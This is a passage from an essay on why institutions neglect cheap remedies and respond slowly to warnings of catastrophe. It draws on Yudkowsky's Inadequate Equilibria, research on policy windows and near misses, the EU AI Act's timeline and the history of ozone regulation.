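It is harder to see how a field full of alert and ambitious people could miss such an opportunity. Yudkowsky explains it with a deliberately simple model of academic research, in which every project needs a researcher and a funder. The researchers want citations, and together they take up every visible project that offers at least two citations per day of work. In the first version of the model, the funders are pure altruists who will pay for anything that produces at least one year of healthy life per $100.

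Suppose a project would produce 1,000 healthy years per dollar but hardly any citations. The funders would pay for it, but no researcher applies. This failure is fragile, because it ends as soon as one researcher cares more about health than about citations. A second such researcher would take the next-best project, at perhaps 500 healthy years per dollar, and each additional one would make the field a little more adequate.

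In the second version, the funders want prestige. Yudkowsky jokingly measures it in "microHawkings", and supposes that some funder will always pay $50,000 to be associated with Stephen Hawking. Projects that offer enough citations and prestige still get done, but a project that offers neither does not, even if it would produce 100 healthy years per dollar. One altruist cannot get it done, because an altruistic researcher would find no funder and an altruistic funder would find no qualified researcher.

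The table extends the model to all four combinations, for a project that would greatly improve health but offers few citations and little prestige.

| | Funders want health gains | Funders want prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers want health gains | Done | Undone until an altruistic funder arrives |
| Researchers want citations | Undone until an altruistic researcher arrives | Undone until one altruist of each kind arrives and they find each other |

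The researchers and funders in the model all compete hard for something other than health, and none of them is lazy or stupid. An outsider with a better idea should not expect a welcome, because the researchers need all their time, and the funders all their money, for the competition they are already in. Even a remedy that would take very little of society's time and money can badly set back whoever tries to introduce it.

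The double failure need not be as permanent as it looks in the model, because altruists on the two sides can look for each other, and a charity can bring them together. Yudkowsky describes his employer, MIRI, roughly this way. It is funded by individual donations, so its researchers can work on long, risky projects without competing for space in journals. That explains how MIRI could do work that universities neglected, though it doesn't show that the work was good.

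### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups, though he admits the grouping is somewhat arbitrary. His main example is the American treatment of babies who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades the fat in their feed came from soybean oil, and many of them suffered liver damage. In a small trial he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. For years nobody could legally sell the fish-oil mixture across state lines, and in 2016 doctors still needed special permission to use it.

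Sometimes the people who make a decision do not benefit from making it well. Researchers could have run a large trial to settle the question of the oils, but it would have brought them little fame, because journals favour new discoveries over confirmations. A president considering Shulman and Thornley's package likewise has little to gain personally.

In other cases, someone has information that a decision-maker needs but cannot pass it on credibly. Economists illustrate this with used cars. A sound car may be worth $10,000, but buyers who fear a hidden defect will offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, which leaves a higher share of bad cars on the market and makes buyers even more suspicious. Yudkowsky thinks public warnings have the same problem, because people hear so many urgent appeals that they can't pick out the honest and important ones.

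Even if experts worry about rare catastrophes more than the public does, as Wiener holds, ordinary voters find it especially hard to tell whether that worry is justified. The argument for hope faces the same difficulty, because it relies on leaders finding the best experts by signs such as Nobel prizes. A Nobel prize is hard to fake, but it is poor evidence of good judgment about dangers outside the winner's subject.

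The last group consists of bad equilibria that nobody can escape by acting alone. In a Nash equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Buyers and sellers use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because each group finds the other there. The first person to switch to a better site would find it empty, even if everyone would gain by moving together. Famous academic journals keep their position in much the same way. Universities hire people who publish in them, so the best researchers send their work there, and the journals stay famous.

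Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 researchers put a great deal of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems safe goals. He argues that a researcher who switched to alignment on their own would have given up publications and grants that colleagues still needed for their careers. This equilibrium was not permanent, since interest in alignment had grown considerably by the time he published the book.

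In such cases, once everybody has moved to a better website, nobody wants to go back, unlike the hockey players, each of whom would gain by taking the helmet off again. A single coordinated move can therefore rescue a neglected research field. But if a race between AI developers resembles the hockey game, it needs a rule that somebody enforces for as long as the race lasts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, admired this analysis but doubted that it was needed to explain most failures. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he eventually reached one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. This estimate comes from memory and may not apply to governments. Still, the two explanations predict different results when an official is replaced. The new official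 may fix the problem if the old one was just stubborn, but will probably soon behave the same way if the incentives are to blame.

People can easily blame a failure on the wrong cause. A commenter on Aaronson's review, Douglas Knight, suggested that the biggest obstacle to the better baby feed was probably the manufacturer's own decision not to seek American approval. Yudkowsky himself warns that anyone can invent a story of inadequacy for almost anything, and recommends checking what else would be true if the story were. For example, if babies were dying because their parents didn't care, few parents would have made great efforts to save them. But some drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil mixture from a Boston hospital.

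### Whether to trust one's own judgement

An outsider who thinks they have found an unused remedy may be wrong about it, even in a field with terrible incentives. Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should give hardly any weight to the view they find most persuasive, and in almost all cases should adopt an idealised consensus of experts instead.

The best argument for this view is that an outsider and the experts can each think the other is reasoning badly. Both will feel sure of being right, so that feeling cannot settle the matter. People are also poor judges of their own ability. In the study that gave the Dunning–Kruger effect its name, people who scored in the bottom half of a test typically thought they had beaten about 60% of the others. If feeling right is such weak evidence, the outsider has to rely on differences that anyone can check, such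 as training and experience, and these usually favour the experts.

People who defer to experts can still state their own view. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes what someone would believe on their own reading of the evidence from what they believe after allowing for everybody else's opinion. A person might put the probability of a claim at 0.8 on the first basis and 0.6 on the second. Publishing the 0.8 and acting on the 0.6 is usually more useful. If everyone published only the second number, the same opinions would be counted several times, and the consensus would look better supported than it was.

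Yudkowsky answers that how far to trust experts depends on the institution, and in particular on whether its members gain by being right and whether others can correct them when they are wrong. He defers completely to the market on the price of large companies' shares, and much less to a committee whose members lose nothing by their mistakes. He adds that choosing between experts who already disagree is much easier than outdoing them, just as picking the likely winner among four runners is easier than winning the race.

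Yudkowsky also recommends cheap tests. His wife had severe winter depression, and sitting in front of a bright lamp, the standard treatment, had not helped. He could find no study of much stronger lighting, but he did not take this as proof that the idea was bad, and he spent about $600 on some 130 bulbs for their home. Her symptoms mostly disappeared. One patient with no comparison group proves little about a treatment, and he said he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably, but the test was cheap and a failure would have done little harm. Someone who thinks the world has overlooked a way to prevent extinction cannot run a small private test like this one.

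*Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* accepts the advice to judge each case separately but finds it fairly obvious. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Lewis defers to experts, not to the institutions that employ or ignore them. Someone can accept everything experts believe about pandemics and still conclude that governments are leaving cheap remedies unused, if the experts say so themselves. As Aaronson summarises the book, outsiders are justified in their view when many insiders may know the outsiders are right but cannot act on it.

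The views conflict when an outsider thinks that the experts themselves are mistaken. One way to settle this is to show the outsider's argument to a sample of the experts and see whether they change their minds. If they reject it after reading it carefully, that counts against the outsider much more than if they had never considered it. The shortage of Friendly AI researchers that Muehlhauser described in 2014 could have arisen because few people had looked at the problem, rather than because people had looked and found nothing to worry about.

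### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's leading example of an outsider who knew better than the experts concerns Japan's central bank. He believed that the bank was creating too little money, which was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. He got this view from economists' blogs, in particular Scott Sumner's, whose arguments he found convincing. His theory could explain how such a large mistake might last. Only the bank's governors could change the policy, and they received no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw the mistake could not profit from it, because the prices of Japanese shares already reflected it.

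In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, the bank changed course and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP, its output adjusted for inflation, immediately grew by 2.3% after a downward trend. He took this as a rare case of a government trying the policy he favoured and showing that he was right.

A reader questioned the example when it appeared online in 2017, noting that Japan's GDP per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, not far behind the American rate of 2.0%. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compared the claim with official data. He reports that the data do not show real output falling before 2013, except during the global recession that followed the financial crisis. Output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett saw no significant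 change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Japan also did not have substantial and lasting inflation before 2022, although the bank was aiming for 2%.

Barnett objected that the book used the case as one of its two main examples of knowing better than the experts, and that the success it described was not visible in the figures. He did not say that the bank had been wrong to create more money, and he did not strongly disagree with Sumner's general views.

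Sumner replied that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, but that plenty of evidence still supported the policy. Share prices had reacted as if it would help growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Japan's working-age population was also growing much more slowly than before, which should have slowed economic growth, so a steady trend could mean that the policy was working. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett found this reasonable and agreed that the policy could have had a modest benefit for several years.

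Other readers argued that Japan had never fully tried the recommended policy. As they understood Sumner and Yudkowsky, the bank had to create enough money to produce inflation, and very little inflation followed. On this reading, Yudkowsky's prediction was never tested, and he was wrong to record it as confirmed. Barnett accepted that the bank might not have gone far enough. But he said it had made a large change, and if the old policy had cost trillions, even a partial correction should have had a noticeable effect.

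The growth figures cannot settle the dispute, as some rough arithmetic shows. Japan's economy produced about $5 trillion a year. If, for illustration, output had been 4% below its potential for ten years, the country would have lost about $2 trillion. Closing that gap over four years would have added about one percentage point to growth each year. By Barnett's figures, real growth from 2013 to 2017 was only about 1% a year, so almost all of it would have had to come from the new policy. That seems unlikely, but Sumner's point about the working-age population makes it possible, and an incomplete correction would have been even harder to see.

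Some readers defended the book by saying that the example only illustrated a theory that stands without it. That is true of the claim about incentives, because the governors could have made a costly mistake for years without losing anything by it, whatever happened to output after 2013. The correction does more to weaken the claim that a careful amateur can often tell when this has happened. As Barnett argued, Yudkowsky presumably chose a case that stood out in his memory as a success, so an error in it is evidence about how reliable his other judgements of this kind are. He may have picked the right economist and still misread the evidence that seemed to confirm his choice.

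### What a single failure can show

An outsider can tell little from an institution's incentives alone about whether it is making a mistake, and needs evidence about the policy itself. Yudkowsky said he would not have been surprised to find the Bank of Japan competent, or very surprised to find it incompetent. Studying its incentives can help an outsider work out how long a mistake might last, who could correct it, and whether that would take a new governor, better information or a coordinated move by many people.

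The competence of a whole civilisation is even harder to judge, and a single striking failure does little to settle it. Suppose two civilisations each have 1,000 cheap remedies available, and the more competent one leaves 50 unused while the other leaves 400. A critic who looks for an unused remedy will find one in either, so the example doesn't help tell them apart. If the critic instead picked one remedy at random, it would be eight times as likely to be unused in the less competent civilisation. Yudkowsky says his stories about Japan and the light bulbs are cherry-picked, which is reasonable for explaining an idea, but they can't be used to measure how often societies fail.

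A better measure would start with a list of remedies that somebody drew up before checking which were in use. It would also have to cover each part of society separately, because competence varies so much even within one profession. Yudkowsky's worst examples come from American medicine, but so does one of his best. He reports that when anaesthetists began to track their patients' outcomes and adopted some simple monitoring standards, the patients' death rate fell by a factor of a hundred.

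The result would also depend on when somebody checked. For years Yudkowsky's standard example of an unused remedy was a five-item checklist, with steps as simple as hand-washing, for inserting and handling the tubes that carry drugs into large veins. By his figures, infections from these tubes killed 60,000 Americans a year, and the checklist could prevent at least half of them. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to take such precautions more widely and infections had fallen by 43% nationwide, so he needed another example.

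## How warnings become action, and how long it takes

American hospitals eventually adopted the precautions that Yudkowsky thought they were ignoring, but it took years, and patients died in the meantime. Delay matters even more when a danger is growing, because a remedy that would have worked at the start may be too small by the time anyone applies it.

### Where warnings stop

A warning usually has to pass through five stages before it makes anyone safer. Someone detects the danger, people with influence come to believe in it, the public or politicians pay attention, a government or company decides what to do, and officials and workers carry out the decision. The order can vary, and an agency may deal with a danger the public has never heard of, but a warning can stop at any stage.

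Detection fails if nobody looks, or if the people who notice a problem don't report it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of two decades of flight anomalies at NASA. The study found that NASA kept better records of near misses, events that could have become disasters, when its leaders showed that they valued safety. The shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 with seven astronauts aboard, launched during a period when staff reported few near misses.

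Belief is difficult because even a good alarm for a rare danger is usually false. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster threatens in one year out of 100, and that experts raise the alarm in 90% of the dangerous years and 5% of the safe ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is then:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

More than five alarms in six are false, so people who have lived through several may stop listening. Responding to every alarm would still be worthwhile if the response prevented the disaster and cost less than 15% of the damage.

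False alarms may do less harm to belief than this suggests. Dillon, who studies decisions about risk at Georgetown University, describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left their homes to escape Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions whether to leave again. But these people knew what a hurricane could do, and they might be less patient with false alarms about something that has never happened.

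A government can believe a warning, make a plan and still fail to carry it out. New Orleans had an emergency plan when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, but the mayor and his staff did not execute it, according to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*. The federal government's response plan was only months old. Many governments had likewise heard warnings of a pandemic before 2020 but were not ready for one.

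### Why public attention fades

Public attention can rise and fall while the danger stays the same. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), written when Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in most domestic problems passes through five stages. He called this the issue-attention cycle.

In the pre-problem stage, specialists are already alarmed but most people aren't. In the second stage, a dramatic event makes the public aware of the problem, alarmed by it and enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged and others bored, and by then another problem is usually attracting attention. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention apart from brief revivals of interest.

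Downs thought this was most likely to happen when most people do not suffer much from a problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Many catastrophic risks meet at least the first two conditions. For example, hardly anyone suffers from an engineered pandemic before it happens, and companies make money from the biotechnology that could make one possible.

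Downs pointed out that the agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic stage often outlive the public's interest. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and the agency kept regulating pollution after public attention had moved elsewhere. Hogwood and Peters (1985) compared public concern with changes in the organisation of the American government and found that organisational activity in a policy area peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards.

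Governments therefore respond to public concern, at least by reorganising themselves. The timing does not prove that the concern caused the reorganisation or that the new agencies solved the problem. But it suggests that reformers have little time, and may have to wait for another event if they miss the period of high concern.

### A problem, a remedy and an opportunity

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why attention alone often leads to nothing. He built on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently of one another, and people do not start with a problem and search for the best answer. Some already have a solution and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

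Kingdon divided policy-making into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop and argue over possible remedies, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. A major change becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Bringing them together often takes a policy entrepreneur, somebody who spends time and money promoting a particular remedy.

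Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a remedy may have to exist before policymakers become interested in the problem, because their attention often moves on before anyone can design one. Most policy windows, the periods when major change is possible, close without producing it. For example, if a window stays open for six months and a workable law takes two years to design, work has to start at least eighteen months before the window opens.

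This is a reason to doubt that institutions will act once a danger becomes obvious. People ordinarily have little incentive to spend two years drafting a law that nobody wants yet. Some will do it anyway, because universities, government departments and lobby groups pay people to think about policy. But where a risk has no established experts or industry, the remedies may come mostly from people who set out to address it.

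Kingdon's framework is better at explaining past reforms than at predicting new ones. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment. It is much harder to say beforehand whether a proposal is ready or how long a favourable moment will last.

### When a disaster changes policy

One of the most common ways for a window to open is through a focusing event, the political scientist Thomas Birkland's term for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents, and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, with some trying to widen the debate and others trying to contain it.

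A change in the debate did not always change policy. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. When an earthquake happened, a well-organised group of scientists and engineers used it to argue for measures they already wanted, such as stronger buildings and more research. Hurricanes could do just as much damage, but there was no comparable group to argue for ways of reducing it, so Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims.

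The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in March 1989 is the clearest case of a disaster that led to reform. Congress had already argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills, so proposals were ready, and pictures of oil-covered birds made it much harder to keep blocking them. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about seventeen months after the spill. The act also required tankers in American waters to have double hulls, but single-hulled ships were phased out gradually, and the last deadline fell in 2015, about twenty-five years after the act passed.

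A disaster is less likely to settle an argument when both sides have an interpretation ready. Opponents and supporters of nuclear power had organised before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Opponents took the accident as proof that reactors were unsafe, while supporters could reply that the containment building had held and nobody had died.

A disaster can also lead to large changes that have little to do with what went wrong. In his paper on homeland security, Birkland argues that the attacks of September 2001 added little information about the risk of terrorism, which specialists had considered for years, but greatly changed the public's view of it. The emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well, and the more obvious failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency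 (FEMA), which helps states and cities with disasters, into a new Department of Homeland Security.

Birkland thinks this made the country less able to cope with natural disasters. FEMA focused more on terrorism and emergency response, and less on mitigation, which here means limiting damage in advance, for example through building codes and keeping houses off floodplains. Grants paid for equipment against chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, but because politicians spread the money widely, some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington had too little. After Katrina, the government wrote a new national plan with almost no input from the state and local managers who had used the old one.

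The attacks were not the only cause of FEMA's decline. The Bush administration had already ended Project Impact, a programme that helped communities limit damage from disasters, though few studies had tested whether it worked. Katrina might also have overwhelmed a better agency. Still, Birkland's evidence suggests that the United States had not learned a great deal about emergencies, despite the new laws and departments it created after September 2001.

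### What people learn from a narrow escape

It would be much better to learn from near misses than from disasters. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study management at Georgetown, have tested whether people do. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to read about a mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck, and to rate its project manager. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and higher than after the failure. In effect, they judged the manager by the outcome and gave little weight to luck.

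Next, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses make people take more risks. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover from day to day, and could look up information such as estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group read a further paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The danger seemed to feel smaller to them, even if their estimate of the probability of failure stayed the same.

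Near misses can make experts less cautious too. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) gave members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters a choice about flood insurance. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. A second study asked people whether they would leave home when a hurricane threatened. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that those who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to go.

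*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and offshore oil drilling.

In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), visible damage made a similar difference. People who read about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who read about a near miss with obvious harm or about no near miss at all. Reading about the harmless near miss seemed to discourage protection by making people more optimistic in general. Their appetite for risk did not change.

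Some extra confidence after an escape is reasonable, even when the overall estimate of risk should rise. A homeowner thinks that severe storms come in either 5% or 20% of years, and that such a storm has either a 10% or a 40% chance of destroying the house. If both possibilities are equally likely in each case, the annual risk is 12.5% × 25%, or about 3.1%. Then a severe storm comes and the house survives. By Bayes' rule, the homeowner should lower the chance that a storm destroys the house from 25% to 22%. But the storm is also evidence that storms are common, so the chance of one rises from 12.5% to 17%. The annual risk is now about 3.7%, and the homeowner should be slightly more worried than before.

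People who become more confident after a harmless escape may be considering only that their house survived. However, most of the experiments used imaginary situations, and the study of Hurricanes Bertha and Fran found little effect on real evacuations. The experiments are therefore good evidence that harmless escapes can mislead people, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

### What makes a warning shot informative

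A warning shot is a visible, survivable incident that shows a larger danger is real. Many people hope that one will come before any catastrophe and prompt institutions to act. Whether it would do so depends mainly on whether the harm is visible, the cause is clear, there is no easy excuse, and a remedy is ready.

Visible harm matters because, in experiments, near misses that did no damage tended to reassure people. People also need a clear cause to know what to fix. After September 2001, the United States reorganised an agency whose work had not been the main problem. If no remedy is ready, the chance to act may pass before anyone has developed one.

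An incident should change a reasonable person's mind less when it has another plausible explanation. Suppose someone gives a danger a 10% chance of being real, and an incident had a 50% chance of happening if the danger is real but only 5% if it isn't. After the incident, they should raise the probability to about 53%. But if ordinary carelessness would have caused the same incident 40% of the time even if the danger weren't real, they should raise it only to about 12%. An organisation that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to offer such an explanation, which will sometimes be true.

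An incident can also move people to act without informing them. According to Birkland, the September 2001 attacks led to enormous changes, although specialists learned little about the risk from them. Conversely, engineers may learn a great deal from a near miss that never reaches the newspapers, but be unable to get the money to act on what they learned.

The Exxon Valdez spill met most of the conditions. Everyone could see the harm and the ship that had caused it, and Congress had proposals in front of it after fourteen years of arguing over a bill. Congress changed the rules for tankers, even though the company and the public could have put all the blame on the captain, who had been drinking that evening. Few early signs of a new kind of catastrophe will be so easy to interpret. The danger will be unfamiliar, experts will probably disagree about the cause, and lawmakers will not have a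 bill that they have already debated for years.

### How much a danger grows in the meantime

Suppose that a hazard doubles every d months, and that a response takes L months to go from the first warning to having an effect. By that time, the hazard has grown by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

With a lag of 24 months, the hazard only doubles if its doubling time, d, is 24 months, but it grows 64-fold if d is 4 months. The table gives the growth factor for some other combinations of lag and d.

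| Hazard doubles every | 12-month lag | 24-month lag | 60-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 | 32,768 |

If a hazard is growing, a response designed for its current size will be too small by the time it is ready. With a 24-month lag and a doubling time of four months, officials would have to plan for a hazard 64 times as large as the one they see today, and it would be hard to persuade anyone to pay for that. Speed also matters much more when a hazard grows quickly. Acting four months sooner halves the final size of a hazard that doubles every four months, but reduces one that doubles every two years by only about 11%.

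Uncertainty about the doubling time makes this worse. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 months or 24 months, a planner who uses the average of 14 months would expect growth by a factor of about 3.3 over a 24-month lag. But the factor would be 64 in the faster case and 2 in the slower one, so the expected factor is 33, about ten times the planner's estimate.

Growth cannot keep doubling for ever, as it does in the model. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and a technology may run out of money, materials or customers. The 32,768 in the table is a reason to doubt that growth could continue so long, not a forecast. The lag can also shorten, because people act faster when they are frightened. Even a partial early response can slow the growth.

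Risk also does not necessarily rise in proportion to capability. A machine that can do tasks twice as long, or a laboratory that can make DNA twice as cheaply, may not be twice as dangerous, because the danger depends on who uses the technology, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Capability might double many times with no serious risk and then pass a point where the risk jumps. The formula works best for things that are harmful in themselves, such as infections, and much less well for a general measure of technical progress.

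Defences can grow too. In Leigh's model, risk depends on both dangerous capability and defensive capacity. If dangerous capability doubles every four months and defensive capacity every six, then over 24 months the first grows 64-fold and the second 16-fold, so the ratio between them grows fourfold. If risk depends on that ratio, a fourfold increase is still bad, but much less alarming than a 64-fold one.

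### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, shows how long the lag can be in practice. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which developers build into many products. Interest in these models rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and lawmakers added rules for them during the negotiations.

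| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a provisional deal | 32 |
| May 2024 | Governments give final approval | 37 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
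| August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin | 63 |

The decision took 37 months, and another 26 passed after final approval before the enforcement powers began. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Much of the delay was deliberate, because companies needed time to change their practices and the Commission had to hire staff and work out what the duties meant in detail.

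For general-purpose models, a fairer starting point is the release of ChatGPT, about 44 months before the enforcement powers began. In that time, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 3.6-fold, and one that doubles every year grows about 13-fold. These figures overstate how long companies were free to do as they liked, because companies could see the rules coming and the duties applied a year before the Commission could impose fines for breaking them.

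The timetable also supports Kingdon's point about preparation. When ChatGPT made the subject urgent, lawmakers could add to an AI bill that was already 19 months old. If the Commission had started from nothing in November 2022 and worked at the same pace, its enforcement powers would have begun around February 2028. Frightened European officials might have moved faster, but they would still have had to do the work the Commission had already done.

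### Dangers that allow no second attempt

Most institutions that handle danger well learned to do so from failure. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators examined each crash and changed the design or procedures that caused it. Learning this way requires people to survive the failure, understand it and try again.

Suppose that each use of a new technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that each disaster teaches engineers enough to halve that chance. If society can survive the disasters, however terrible, the risk falls to about 0.6% after three of them. If the first disaster is irreversible, nobody gets to use the lesson. Until it happens, the risk stays at 5% per use, so the chance of getting through 20 uses without a disaster is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A society that relies on learning from its mistakes would do well with the first kind of technology and probably be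 ruined by the second, even with the same institutions.

Delay has the same effect if a danger can grow beyond control. Suppose a response works only if it takes effect before the hazard has grown tenfold. Institutions have about 40 months if the hazard doubles every 12 months, but just over 13 if it doubles every four. Congress took longer than 13 months to act after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, even though it already had proposals ready. Institutions may learn to respond faster after missing the deadline, but by then the response no longer works.

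People can still learn from smaller failures, deliberate tests and similar technologies. If Christiano is right that slightly easier versions of each AI control problem will come first, developers could practise on those. But a small failure is useful only if it resembles the large one in the ways that matter. The near-miss experiments also suggest that people may become more confident after a failure that does no harm.

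The alternative is to act before any clear failure, as Wiener recommends for rare catastrophes, but this means acting on weaker evidence. In the earlier example of a good alarm for a rare danger, a society that responded to every alarm would waste its effort more than five times out of six.

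## Risks that were handled and risks that were not

Societies have sometimes acted on weak evidence before a disaster and sometimes failed to prepare for the next one even after several. The table compares six risks often cited in arguments about whether civilisation deals with catastrophic risks by default. The delay is the time from the first credible warning to the first large collective response, and both dates involve some judgement.

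| Risk | First credible warning | Delay | Main response | Cost and who bore it | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 13 years, to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Countries phased out almost all the chemicals | About $21 billion for the United States, by an official estimate in the 1980s; chemical companies and their customers | Small, but full recovery will take decades |
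| Year-2000 computer fault | 1971 | About 25 years, to mass repairs in the mid-1990s | Owners repaired or replaced their systems | $300–600 billion worldwide, by an estimate from the time; mostly the owners | None from that date; a similar fault is due in 2038 |
| Asteroid impacts | 1980 | 18 years, to NASA's survey goal of 1998 | Astronomers found over 90% of nearby asteroids wider than 1 km | A few million dollars a year at first; American taxpayers | In 2025, more than half of those wider than 140 m were still unknown |
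| Pandemics | 1992 | 13 years, to new international health rules in 2005 | Countries agreed to report outbreaks, but many stayed unprepared | About $30 billion a year recommended; governments, which paid only part of it | High |
| Climate change | 1896 in theory; 1979 in an official American review | 18 years from 1979, to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 | Treaties, subsidies and cheaper clean energy | About $2 trillion a year of clean-energy investment, much of it profitable; companies, households and taxpayers | About 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies |
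| Nuclear war | 1945 | 18 years, to the hotline and partial test ban of 1963 | Treaties, hotlines and fewer warheads | Little money; governments gave up some weapons | About 12,000 warheads |

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made refrigerators safer, because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. Aerosol cans later became the biggest use of CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects the Earth from sunlight. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier.

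American consumers reacted by quickly cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most aerosols. Neither step cost much, since hardly anyone depended on spray cans.

For several years after that, the response went backwards. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had told the Senate that the theory was "purely speculative". Little happened after Ronald Reagan became president, and some American negotiators said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. European governments preferred voluntary codes, partly because their chemical companies warned of lost jobs. The United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, but Europe overtook it.

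In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, as its work on substitutes progressed. Sunstein thinks the company's reasons remain unclear, but suggests that CFCs were not very profitable and that American producers expected to beat foreign rivals at selling the replacements.

The Reagan administration was still divided, with the budget office opposing strict controls and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favouring them. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the value of the lives saved from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls. The advisers and the EPA both expected ozone loss to cause more than five million extra skin-cancer deaths by 2165. Many of the victims would not be born for decades, and Sunstein notes that the low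 discount rate in the official analysis could count as altruism towards future Americans.

The ozone treaty therefore came about largely through ordinary motives, including fear of cancer and the hope of selling substitutes. But it also depended on a few people. Rowland and Molina found a danger that no company had reason to look for, and EPA officials kept arguing for controls when others in the government did not want them. Without these people, the same motives might have produced a treaty some years later, after more damage.

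Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The organization's bulletin, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010.

Weather can hide the ozone layer's recovery in any single year. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026) reports that the 2026 ozone hole peaked on 12 September at about 5 million square kilometres above average, when the air high above the South Pole was unusually cold. Scientists need long records to separate such swings from real changes, but the WMO warns that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global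 monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### Montreal and Kyoto

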